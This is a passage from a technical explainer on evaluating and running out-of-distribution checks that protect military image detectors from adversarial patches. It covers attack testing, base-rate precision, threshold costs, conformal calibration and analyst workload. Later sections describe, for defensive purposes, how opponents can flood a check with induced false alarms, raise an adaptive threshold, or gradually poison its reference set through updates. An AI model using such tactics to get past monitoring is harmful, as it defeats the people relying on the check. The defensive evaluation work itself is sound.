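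The tester should attack the OOD score in both directions, recording how often an attacker could make an unfamiliar vehicle pass the check and how often they could make a harmless scene trigger an alarm.

Physical trials should vary distance, viewing angle, light, weather, background and sensor. They should also test the same vehicle without a patch and with a random pattern the same size as the patch. Without these comparisons, a tester can't separate the effect of the adversarial design from that of covering part of the roof or of poor imaging conditions.

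### Signs that the attack was too weak

Most strong digital attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer or the score. Some defences hide this information without making the model more robust. For example, rounding colours to eight levels gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same. A standard attack then makes no progress, but an attacker who replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation may succeed.

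Certain results suggest that this has happened, or that the tester has set up the attack badly:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack that sees only the system's answers beats one that uses gradients | The gradient attack has more information and should do at least as well |
| One large step beats many small ones | More steps should allow a more precise attack |
| Patterns made for another model work better than patterns made for this one | The attacker should gain from access to the real target |
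| Some attacks fail even with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole image with one of empty ground |
| An adaptive attack does worse than an ordinary one | The attacker could have used the ordinary one |

RODEO's results look reasonable by the first of these tests. When each CIFAR-10 class in turn was treated as the familiar one, its average AUROC was 0.856 under an attack without gradients and 0.702 under the main gradient attack. Two stronger standard attacks gave 0.693 and 0.705, so no single attack was clearly the most effective. A tester can run several attacks and count the check as beaten on an image if any of them succeeds.

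A weak attack can also make a system look safe even when nothing is hidden from the attacker. In the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, a one-step attack changed the CIFAR-10 classifier's answer for 59% of images, while a many-step version did so for 99.9%. They advise against relying on the one-step attack, and recommend testing on larger and more varied images than those in CIFAR-10 and improving the attack until the defence fails. Test reports are more useful to defence buyers when they show where a check fails.

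The report should therefore give results at several attack strengths, as in the ROSS table, because a single average would hide the point at which the check stops working. For patches, strength could mean the share of the vehicle covered, the number of patches or the number of designs the attacker may try. The report should also give the joint success rate at each strength, because a drop in AUROC doesn't measure how many harmful errors went undetected.

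### How many trials are enough

A check that misses nothing in a small trial may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

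With no misses in 30 trials, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single miss in 30 trials would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 15%. A tester would need about 300 attacks in snow without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate there is below 1%. If the 300 attacks were spread over six kinds of weather, they would support that claim only for the mixture.

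Independent trials are hard to get from video. Woo and Lee used 7,351 frames of physical images, which at 25 frames per second is less than five minutes of video showing three cars. A stronger test would use different patterns, vehicles and days, and count each pass as one trial.

The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that the tester tried. It treats them as a random sample of the attacks the system will face, but an adversary chooses attacks because they work. More trials with the same pattern can make the estimate for that pattern more precise, but they can't show how well the check would perform against a more effective one. Part of the budget should therefore go to an independent team that gets credit for finding failures.

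### DARPA's SABER programme

Through SABER, DARPA is trying to build such a team for the Pentagon. According to the agency's programme description, *SABER*, the team will serve as a model for regular testing, and the ground and air vehicles it attacks could enter service within one to three years. Lessons about drone cameras may carry over to other surveillance systems more easily than lessons about satellite tiles, which the description doesn't mention.

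DARPA says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated such attacks in military operations. Fielded systems may be more vulnerable than their developers believe, or attacks that work in a car park may fail in dust, smoke and constant movement.

The description contains no test results and no information on whether the systems under attack will include input checks. For a buyer, the most useful result would be a comparison of attacks with the check switched on and off. DARPA would have to let the team redesign its attacks after switching the check on. Otherwise, the comparison would measure only how well the check handles an attacker who doesn't know about it.

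## Setting the alarm threshold

Attacking a system with its check on and then off shows how many attacks the check stops, but not how many harmless images it flags in normal use. Both numbers depend on the threshold. Attacks are so rare in most feeds that even a good check can raise hundreds of false alarms for each attack it catches.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be attacks, depends on how common attacks are. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

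precision = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the base rate (the share of all images that are attacked), *d* is the share of attacked images the check flags, and *a* is the false alarm rate. When *p* is very small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so false alarms can outnumber true ones even when *a* is low and the check flags every attacked image.

The classic account of this problem, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concerns systems that search computer logs for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 sick people but also about 10,000 healthy ones, so a person who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher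 figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of the same mistake in a civilian use of cameras, the inspection of structures for damage.

Axelsson then imagined a small office network that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, a detector that catches both intrusions can raise only one false alarm a day. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, it raises about 100 a day, and precision falls to about 2%. He compared these requirements with published test results. Detectors that flag anything unusual, which are the most similar to an OOD check, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, though he found only one study of them with a strong theoretical basis. More than 20 years later, *Base-Rate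 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concluded that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails.

### One day of satellite tiles

Suppose a satellite feed delivers 100,000 tiles a day, ten of which are attacked, and an analyst spends 30 seconds on each flag. The table compares two thresholds for the same check. All the rates are assumed.

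| | Tiles | Flagged, loose threshold | Flagged, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98,000 | 4,900 (5%) | 98 (0.1%) |
| Benign shift | 1,990 | 1,194 (60%) | 398 (20%) |
| Attacked | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,102 | 499 |
| Precision | – | 0.13% | 0.60% |
| Review time | – | 51 hours | 4 hours |

The loose threshold raises more flags in a day than six analysts could review in eight-hour shifts. One analyst can review the strict threshold's flags in half a shift, but the check then misses seven of the ten attacks.

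About four fifths of the loose threshold's false alarms come from familiar tiles, while about four fifths of the strict threshold's come from benign shifts. Raising the threshold further would therefore do little to reduce the false alarms from benign shifts. If the developer retrained the detector and extended the reference set so that half of the benign shifts became familiar, the strict threshold's false alarms would fall from 496 to about 298.

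The workload can also change overnight. If the first snow of winter caused a benign shift in 50,000 familiar tiles, the strict threshold would flag about 10,400 tiles and create 87 hours of work. A threshold chosen in summer could therefore make the check unusable in winter.

The loose threshold is not unusual. *Out of distribution data*, part of the documentation for the Pentagon-funded library DataEval, includes an example that sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the reference scores, which flags 5% of the reference data. The example shows how to run the software and isn't a recommendation for live use. A developer who copied that threshold for this feed would get 4,900 false alarms a day from familiar tiles alone.

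### Precision at different base rates

Nobody knows how many tiles an adversary will attack. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For the two thresholds above, the range might look like this:

| Attacked tiles per 100,000 | Precision, loose threshold | Precision, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.06% |
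| 10 | 0.13% | 0.60% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 38% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 98% |

The last row represents a typical laboratory test, in which half the images are attacked. A supplier could truthfully advertise 93% precision based on such a test, even if more than 99% of the check's alarms would be false in use.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes another detector whose precision fell when positives were rarer. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two collections where at least 82% of the items were positive, but was 18.3% on a collection where 10.5% were positive. Bayes' rule had predicted 17.7%, so the change in base rate was enough to explain the drop.

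The base rate can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the ensemble's precision would be 13% and the single detector's 57%, because the ensemble's false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. This reversed the practical conclusion from the paper's main comparison.

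A user can raise the base rate by checking fewer images. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests concentrating checks on high-value decisions. Suppose that 1,000 of the tiles in the worked day show airfields and depots, and that five of the ten attacks are among them. If the error rates stay the same, the loose threshold would flag about 65 of these tiles, four of them attacks. Precision would be 6% and the review would take about half an hour, but the five attacks on other tiles would go unchecked.

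### The cost of a missed attack

A rule for choosing between thresholds is to add up the cost of their errors:

total cost = false alarms × cost of a false alarm + missed attacks × cost of a miss

The loose threshold raises 5,598 more false alarms than the strict one and catches five more attacks. It is therefore the better choice if a missed attack does more harm than 5,598/5, or about 1,120, false alarms. The same calculation can be used to decide whether a check is worth using at all, assuming the analyst recognises every attack that comes up for review.

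| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 165 | No check |
| 165 to 1,120 | Strict threshold |
| 1,120 to 47,000 | Loose threshold |
| Above 47,000 | Review every tile |

All these limits depend on the base rate. If only one tile in 100,000 were attacked instead of ten, each limit would be about ten times as high.

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, express the rule as a slope. The developer should keep lowering the threshold while the detection rate rises at least this many times as fast as the false alarm rate:

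slope = (1 − *p*)/*p* × 1/*C*

*C* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. With a base rate of 0.01% and a *C* of 1,000, the slope is 10. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raises the detection rate by 50 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 5.6. That ratio is 8.9, which is below 10, so the strict threshold is slightly better. When attacks are rare enough, no threshold satisfies the rule, and the user would do better to switch the check off, hire more reviewers or buy a better check.

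Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied a similar rule to a simulated Air Force computer network with 43 attacks in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that a miss is as harmful as 500 false alarms. The best setting for one detector caught 72% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.015%, or about 31 attacks and 99 false alarms in a day. The strict threshold in the tile example has a false alarm rate about 33 times higher.

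The harm from a false alarm is fairly easy to estimate from the analyst's time and what else the analyst could have found in that time. Ulvila and Gaffney advise organisations to estimate the harm from a miss using their own experience, but an army has little such experience because undetected attacks go unrecorded. The harm from a miss also varies enormously. A hidden vehicle may be an empty truck or a missile launcher, and another sensor may see it anyway. A false object that passes the check could lead to a strike on civilians, and that harm can't be expressed well in analyst hours.

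A commander may find it easier to judge the trade-off directly. In the example day, the loose threshold adds 47 hours of review and catches five more attacks, which is more than nine hours per additional attack caught. If that is clearly too much or clearly worthwhile, nobody needs to agree on exactly how many hours catching one more attack is worth.

The developer could instead set the threshold by the number of flags the team can review. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a paper on finding failed runs by AI agents, recommends this because precision depends so much on the failure rate. Its detector had a precision of at least 97% in a test where 87% of runs failed, but this would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. Two analysts reviewing tiles for eight hours each could handle 1,920 flags a day at 30 seconds per flag. The developer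 should still report the expected miss rate, because a threshold chosen to fit the team's capacity may let most attacks through.

An OOD score isn't a probability of attack, and converting it into one would take many labelled attacks from real operations. If the check did return that probability, the threshold would be simpler to choose. The user could flag every tile whose probability exceeds 1/(1 + *C*), where *C* is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. If a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the user would review any tile with a probability above about 0.1%. This rule goes back to work such as *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

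### Conformal calibration

A developer can control false alarms on familiar images without knowing anything about attacks. The method, conformal calibration, begins by setting aside *n* familiar images that played no part in training the model or building the score. The check scores these calibration images. For a new image *x* with OOD score *S*(*x*), it then computes a p-value:

*p*-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above *S*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

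Suppose four of 999 calibration tiles score at least as high as the new tile. The new tile's p-value is then (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. A check that flags p-values up to 1% would flag this tile, but one that flags p-values only up to 0.1% would pass it.

If the new tile comes from the same source as the calibration tiles, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest. This holds for any network, score or distribution of scores.

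*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A developer has just one set, and its false alarm rate may be above the target. With 999 calibration tiles and a target of 0.1%, the check flags only tiles that score higher than all 999. The chance that the true false alarm rate is above 0.3%, three times the target, is 0.997⁹⁹⁹, or about 5%. With 9,999 calibration tiles, there is the same chance that the rate is above about 0.16%. The paper also offers a stricter p-value that keeps the rate within the target for most calibration sets, but it can catch fewer outliers.

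The number of calibration images also limits how low the target false-alarm rate can be, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of images. A target of one false alarm in 100,000 would need at least 99,999 calibration tiles. If each sensor and season has a separate calibration set, each set must be that large.

Conformal calibration limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. It sets the threshold using only familiar images, so the false alarm guarantee would hold even if the score were a random number. A detector with random scores could meet a 0.1% false alarm target exactly, but it would catch only 0.1% of attacks.

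The guarantee also lapses when conditions change. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states that the calibration and test data must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Snow tiles are not exchangeable with summer tiles. In the worked day, calibration could hold the rate for familiar tiles at 0.1%, but it could not control the 20% rate for benign shifts. *ConfHit* mentions extensions for covariate shift. These usually give more weight to the calibration images most typical of the new conditions, so they need some such images.

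The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the share of flags that fall on familiar images. Bates and colleagues prove that it works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. It would help a defence user little, because a snowy tile counts as a correct flag. Even if it removed all 98 familiar tiles from the strict threshold's flags, precision would rise only from 0.60% to 0.75%.

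Setting the threshold higher can allow for some change in conditions. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) tuned a standard detector to a false alarm rate of 5%. In a simulation, the rate rose above 5% when the noise no longer followed the assumed distribution. A detector designed for many possible distributions kept the rate at 0.83%, but its higher threshold also allowed attackers to do more damage without triggering an alarm.

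DataEval's documentation gives no operational figures, and the studies of OOD scores by Almansour and Tonguz and of patch defences by Zheng and colleagues used prepared image sets. The remaining option is to measure false alarms on the real feed. A buyer can run the check for several weeks and record its flags without showing them to anyone. Because almost every image is harmless, the share flagged is very close to the false alarm rate, and nobody has to label the images. The trial should include the season and weather the force expects to operate in.

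### Combining video frames

A camera running at 25 frames a second records 2,160,000 frames a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the check flags 2,160 harmless frames a day, or one every 40 seconds on average.

A common remedy is to alert the analyst only when the check flags at least three of five consecutive frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a false alarm would need one flagged frame and at least two more among the next four. There are six ways to choose two frames from four, so the expected number of false alarms a day is about:

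2,160,000 × 0.001 × 6 × 0.001² ≈ 0.013

If errors in neighbouring frames were independent, the rule would produce one false alarm every 11 weeks. But the frames are only 0.04 seconds apart, and whatever caused an error in one, such as glare from a wet road, will probably still be there in the next. If each error lasts one second, the 2,160 flagged frames a day form about 86 runs of 25. Every run triggers an alarm, so the analyst gets one about every 17 minutes. Merging consecutive flags into a single alarm would achieve the same reduction without the rule.

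The number of false alarms per hour depends on how long errors last, which a developer can learn only from real video. A supplier should therefore report the number measured on harmless video, because one calculated from the false-alarm rate for single frames could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

Combining frames should still help to detect attacks that stay in view. Axelsson acknowledged that an intruder who remains in a network may leave traces in many events, which would make detection easier than in his example. If a check flags a patched vehicle in 60% of frames, and the flags are independent, the three-in-five rule has a 68% chance of raising an alarm within the first five frames and will almost certainly raise one soon afterwards. The rule cannot raise an alarm for a vehicle that is visible for only two frames.

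A developer might instead combine the p-values of all the images in a window. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues show that conformal p-values are dependent even when the images are independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration set. By their formula, a nominal error rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when a batch contains three times as many images as the calibration set, but only about 5.5% for a window of 64 images with 1,000 calibration images. This dependence therefore matters more for large batches of satellite tiles than for short video windows, where the similarity of neighbouring frames is a much bigger concern.

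### Cumulative sums and their delay

Counting flags discards information, because a frame just below the threshold counts the same as a completely ordinary one. A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, adds up the scores themselves. After each frame, it updates a running total *G*:

*G*_new = max(0, *G*_old + *S* − *k*)

*S* is the frame's OOD score and *k* is an allowance, usually set between the average score of normal frames and the average score of frames the developer wants to detect. Normal frames bring the total back towards zero, while a run of slightly high scores increases it. The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit *h*.

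In an invented example, normal frames average 0.20 and attacked frames average 0.50, so *k* is the midpoint, 0.35. The limit is 0.50, and an attack begins at frame 3.

| Frame | OOD score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 (alarm) |

A single-frame threshold of 0.70 would have missed all of these frames. The cumulative sum catches the attack at its fourth frame.

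The average delay is roughly *h* divided by the amount by which attacked frames exceed *k*. A limit of 0.50 would be too low for most cameras, because one second of glare could exceed it. With a limit of 15, the same attack would take about 100 frames, or four seconds of video, to detect. If the attacked frames averaged only 0.40, the delay would be 300 frames, or 12 seconds. An attack that keeps the average below 0.35 may never trigger an alarm, so an attacker who knows *k* can aim to stay below it.

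The delay is much longer with satellites. If a satellite photographs a site once a day, collecting even the four images in the table takes four days, and a mobile launcher may have left by then. Cumulative sums are therefore better suited to continuous video, or to slow changes such as a deteriorating sensor.

Raising *h* usually reduces false alarms much faster than it lengthens the detection delay, but only if the scores are nearly independent. Ten minutes of fog, for example, would push the total over almost any practical value of *h*. The developer should tune *h* on long recordings that include such conditions, and decide beforehand whether fog should trigger an alarm.

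*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma in computer networks, where acting on every signal wastes effort if attackers are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, in which the response depends on time as well as the signal. In surveillance, waiting does little harm while a vehicle is parked, but much more once someone is about to act on the detection. An alarm threshold that suits routine monitoring may therefore raise alarms too slowly for targeting.

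### Opponents who cause false alarms

The false alarms in the calculations so far are accidental, but an adversary can also cause them on purpose. Schneier (2012), in *Using False Alarms to Disable Security*, describes how thieves repeatedly set off an art gallery's alarm without entering the building. The guards found nothing and disabled at least one alarm, and the thieves then came in through a balcony door. The idea is old, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 to tackle an alarm during a building's working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

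*Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes induced false alarms as a denial-of-service attack on the people who respond. It notes that after three to five false alarms at a site in a year, many police forces stop sending a car until someone else has checked the site. In one scenario, a thief waits for a stormy night so that the guards blame the weather for the alarms. An adversary could similarly attack during the first snow of winter, when an input check is already flagging thousands of benign inputs.

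Software detectors are vulnerable to the same tactic. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) alters text so that an attack detector raises an alarm while the classifier it protects still gives the right answer. A moderator who checks the alarm sees nothing wrong and gradually loses trust in the detector. That work covers only text, but the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues showed that small changes to familiar photographs can also make OOD scores fail. An opponent trying to trigger alarms from overhead cameras may not need an optimised pattern, because anything visibly unfamiliar on the ground could raise the score. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) adds that a stream of false positives can slow the system, which matters for checks that send flagged images to a computationally demanding second stage.

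Cárdenas and colleagues include this threat in their evaluation. If an opponent can make a share *α* of harmless inputs trigger an alarm, the false alarm rate rises from *a* to *α* + *a*(1 − *α*). With the strict threshold and an *α* of 1%, the day's false alarms in the worked example rise from 496 to about 1,490, and the review time from four hours to more than 12. If the analysts still have only four hours and pick flags at random, they will review about one of the three attacks the check caught. Cárdenas and colleagues recommend choosing the detector that performs best under the worst attack of this kind, even if another performs better on average.

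A threshold that adjusts itself to keep the number of flags constant is especially easy to exploit. An opponent can raise it by flooding the system with unfamiliar but harmless scenes, which lets through an attacked tile that would have triggered an alarm the day before. Separate thresholds for each area limit the damage, since a flood of flags from one valley doesn't affect the check on an airfield elsewhere. Software can also group flags from the same place, so that analysts can review a thousand alarms about one field together instead of spending eight hours on them. The opponent can spread the decoys out, but that takes more material and people, and gives the analysts more chances to notice them.

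## Acting on a flag and keeping the check up to date

Even the strict threshold in the worked example produces about 500 flags a day, and the user has to decide what to do with each flagged image.

The easiest response to a flag is to withhold the detector's output. This takes no time, but the lost coverage grows with the number of flags. In the example, the strict threshold would mean withholding output for 0.5% of tiles on the ordinary day and for about 10,400 tiles after the first snow. If each tile is 512 pixels wide and the ground sample distance is 50 centimetres, those 10,400 tiles cover about 680 square kilometres. The screen has to mark this area as unchecked, because an analyst who simply sees no boxes will take it for empty ground and could miss a vehicle hidden there.

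Sending the image to an analyst preserves coverage but creates a queue. All the flags from a satellite image arrive at once, so a single analyst would take four hours to reach the last of the 499. The analyst should therefore review tiles of airfields before tiles of farmland. Besides the score, the analyst needs the original tile, the region that raised the score and an earlier image of the same place. These would often be enough to recognise snow or a dirty lens within seconds.

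A second image helps most when whatever caused the flag has changed. Fog will still be there a second later, but a printed pattern may stop working from another angle. In the phone test by Zheng and colleagues, patch defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on. A drone hovering 60 metres above a car would have to fly about 50 metres sideways to see the roof from 40 degrees off vertical, which takes a few seconds. A satellite that returns three hours later may find a launcher gone, since at 40 kilometres an hour it could have driven 120 kilometres.

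### Comparing with infrared or radar

A pattern printed to mislead a colour camera may not change how warm a vehicle looks or how it reflects radio waves. If an infrared detector finds a vehicle where the colour detector finds none, someone may be hiding it. If the colour detector reports a tank where radar shows flat ground, it may have detected a picture of a tank.

In the one-day worked example, the strict threshold flags three attacked tiles and 496 harmless ones. Suppose all three attacks hide vehicles, and that in two of them, and in 2% of the harmless tiles, the infrared detector finds a vehicle that the colour detector missed. The sensors then disagree on about 12 tiles, two of them attacked. Precision is about 17% among these tiles, up from 0.6% among all the flagged tiles, and an analyst can review them in six minutes. The third attack is among the other 487 tiles, so disagreement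 is useful for deciding which tiles to review first, but not for deciding which to skip.

These rates are invented, and Chen and Chu's simulation can't supply real ones. Real rates would depend on how closely the two images match in place and time. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in two seconds, or 56 pixels at 50 centimetres per pixel, so software that compares the same pixels in both images would report a false disagreement. A parked vehicle with a cold engine may be invisible in infrared. An opponent can also target both sensors, since military decoys may carry heaters and radar reflectors, and some camouflage nets block heat.

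### Falling back to a simpler model

A simpler fallback model gives a less detailed answer that may still be usable. It might report only "vehicle" where the main detector distinguishes ten types, or it might look for movement between frames and ignore appearance. A patch on a vehicle's roof can't easily hide movement, but a motion detector won't find a parked tank. Patches and snow can also cause errors in a simpler model, so the developer has to test the fallback on the same difficult images as the main detector.

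The right response depends mostly on how soon another image is available and how much computing power is on hand.

| Platform | First response | If doubt remains | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera | Zoom or turn the camera, and compare with infrared if it has it | Ask the analyst on duty | Withhold output throughout a long spell of fog |
| Satellite with hours between passes | Send the tile to an analyst with an older image of the site | Order a radar image or wait for the next pass | Wait for the next pass when the target is mobile |
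| Drone with little computing power | Use a small fallback model and fly to another angle | Send a cropped image to the operator | Run a diffusion purifier on board |

A 100-kilobyte cropped image takes 0.8 seconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, so a small drone can usually send a few flagged images for review. The link may fail if the opponent jams radio signals, so the drone should also have a rule for acting alone, such as storing the frame, withholding the label and continuing the patrol.

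### How people handle rare targets

The calculation for the two thresholds assumed that an analyst recognises every attack that comes up for review. Experiments on rare targets make this doubtful, because people who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% of the pictures did, and 30% when 1% did.

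The effect also appears in trained professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. This is probably the closest of these experiments to an analyst's job, because the radiologists were experts with a real workload, although a breast scan is very different from a satellite tile.

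There is some dispute about the cause. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct a hasty answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Some of the misses may therefore have been slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". Later experiments with harder targets still found many misses even when people could correct their answers. An undo button is easy to add, so an analyst's screen should have one anyway, especially given the officer who accepted Maven's outputs one after another.

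For the input check, the comparable figure is the share of attacks among the flags, which is 0.6% at the strict threshold. If analysts miss 30% of the attacks they review at that level, they will find about two of the three flagged attacks, and eight of the day's ten attacks will go unnoticed.

Airport security partly addresses this problem by inserting fictional threats into the X-ray images that screeners review. A supervisor would need to add about 52 tiles with known attacks, or 26 minutes of extra work, to raise the share of attacks among the flags to 10%. If analysts behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, their miss rate might then fall by roughly half. The supervisor could also use the planted tiles to measure how many attacks each analyst misses. The tiles have to look realistic, and the software has to identify each one as planted and remove it before anybody acts on it.

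### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, carrying on when it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. At the strict threshold, a flag raises the chance that a tile is attacked from 0.01% to 0.6%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 0.007%. An analyst therefore has good reason to look at a flagged tile, but the absence of a flag provides almost no reassurance.

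People don't keep compliance and reliance fully separate. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report for a US Army contract, describes an experiment in which students had to keep a moving target centred while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system for failures. The published version of the experiment had 32 participants. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. It reduced both compliance and reliance, while the aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

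Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* reports a related experiment with a task closer to surveillance. Participants flew a simulated drone and searched the ground while an aid monitored the aircraft's systems. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of the unreliable aids had a low threshold, which caused false alerts, and the other had a high threshold, which caused misses. The researchers tracked where participants looked, because someone who doesn't trust a silent aid has to keep checking the instruments. In other experiments with simulated drones, misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks, consistent with this extra checking, and false alarms with worse handling of system failures.

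The evidence is mixed. In another experiment, with aids between 55% and 100% reliable, false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance. In a mine-detection task, participants received advice from a person and from an automatic target recogniser, and the recogniser's false alarm rate did not affect how much they trusted it.

False alarms are still likely to damage trust in an input check more than misses do. Participants in these experiments could often discover that the aid had missed something, but an analyst who never learns of a hidden vehicle has no reason to lose confidence in the check, whereas analysts notice every false alarm. The problem is probably also worse for an input check than in the experiments, because even an aid that is right 60% of the time is far more rewarding to follow than a check whose flags are wrong more than 99% of the time. Grouping flags by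 likely cause, such as snow, sensor fault or suspected patch, could let analysts dismiss flags caused by snow without learning to ignore those for suspected patches.

### Finding out what the check misses

Maintenance begins with a log. Each entry should record the image, its sensor, place and time, the score, the response and the analyst's verdict, along with the versions of the detector, reference set and threshold in use. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether a sudden rise in flags came from the weather or from a recent update.

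A log of flags doesn't record misses, so someone also has to label a sample of unflagged images. Simple random sampling is a poor way to find missed attacks. At the strict threshold, seven of the 99,501 unflagged tiles are attacked, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 7% chance of containing any. For a 95% chance, the team would have to label about 42,600 tiles drawn from several days of images, which would take 355 hours at 30 seconds each.

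The same sample is much more informative about ordinary errors, such as vehicles the detector missed, because these are far more common. A team can also take more of its sample from tiles with scores just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for this. Suppose 2,000 unflagged tiles fall in that band, and the team labels 200 of them and finds two with missed vehicles, which gives an estimate of 20 such tiles in the band. The team then labels 500 of the other 97,501 tiles and finds none. Dividing 3 by 500 shows that the true rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 585 tiles. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the tiles with the lowest scores, so the team can't sample only those near the threshold.

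Planting attacks is a better way to estimate the share of attacks that the check misses. A red team can add known patterns to the live feed, or place real panels in the field, and count how many the check flags. A second sensor can help find a few attacks that the team did not think of. If a vehicle appears on radar but has neither a detection box nor a flag in the colour image, it deserves a closer look, whatever hid it.

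### Updating after a new sensor or region

Harmless images from a new camera may score much higher than those from the old one. Before raising the threshold to stop the flags, the developer should measure the detector's accuracy on labelled images from the new camera. If the accuracy is good, those images belong in the reference set and the developer can set a new threshold. If it is poor, the flags are correct, and the check should keep raising them until the developer has retrained the detector.

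Conformal calibration needs at least 999 harmless images for a target false alarm rate of 0.1%. A feed of 100,000 tiles a day supplies that many in about 14 minutes, but taking fewer tiles a day over many days gives a better calibration set. If possible, the force should run the old and new cameras side by side while it collects these images, so that it doesn't lose coverage.

Each new version should also pass a fixed test before it is deployed. The test needs to include snowy tiles, attacked tiles and a few vehicle types deliberately left out of the training data. If the new version flags fewer of the attacks than the old one did, the developer needs to find out why. The old version should stay available in case the new one fails in the field.

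### When an attacker feeds the update

Regular updates let an opponent change what the check treats as familiar without needing access to any computer. Suppose trucks under patterned covers drive past a surveillance drone every week. The check flags the first few, and analysts dismiss the flags after finding ordinary trucks. If the software adds the dismissed frames to the reference set, the covers become familiar, and one may later hide a launcher without raising a flag.

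An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A reference set contains 1,000 images, measured on a single feature that averages 0. The check flags any image more than 1 away from the average, and an opponent wants to get an image with a value of 2 past the check. Each update adds 100 images, and in the worst case the opponent supplies all of them, with values just within the limit. The first update moves the average to about 0.09, so images with values up to about 1.09 now pass.

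| Update policy | Updates before an image at 2 passes |
|---|---|
| Keep all old images | 19 |
| Replace the 100 oldest images each time | 8 |

No single step looks alarming, and every image the opponent supplies passes the check. Replacing old images keeps the set current but makes the attack more than twice as fast. An opponent who supplied only some of the new images would need longer.

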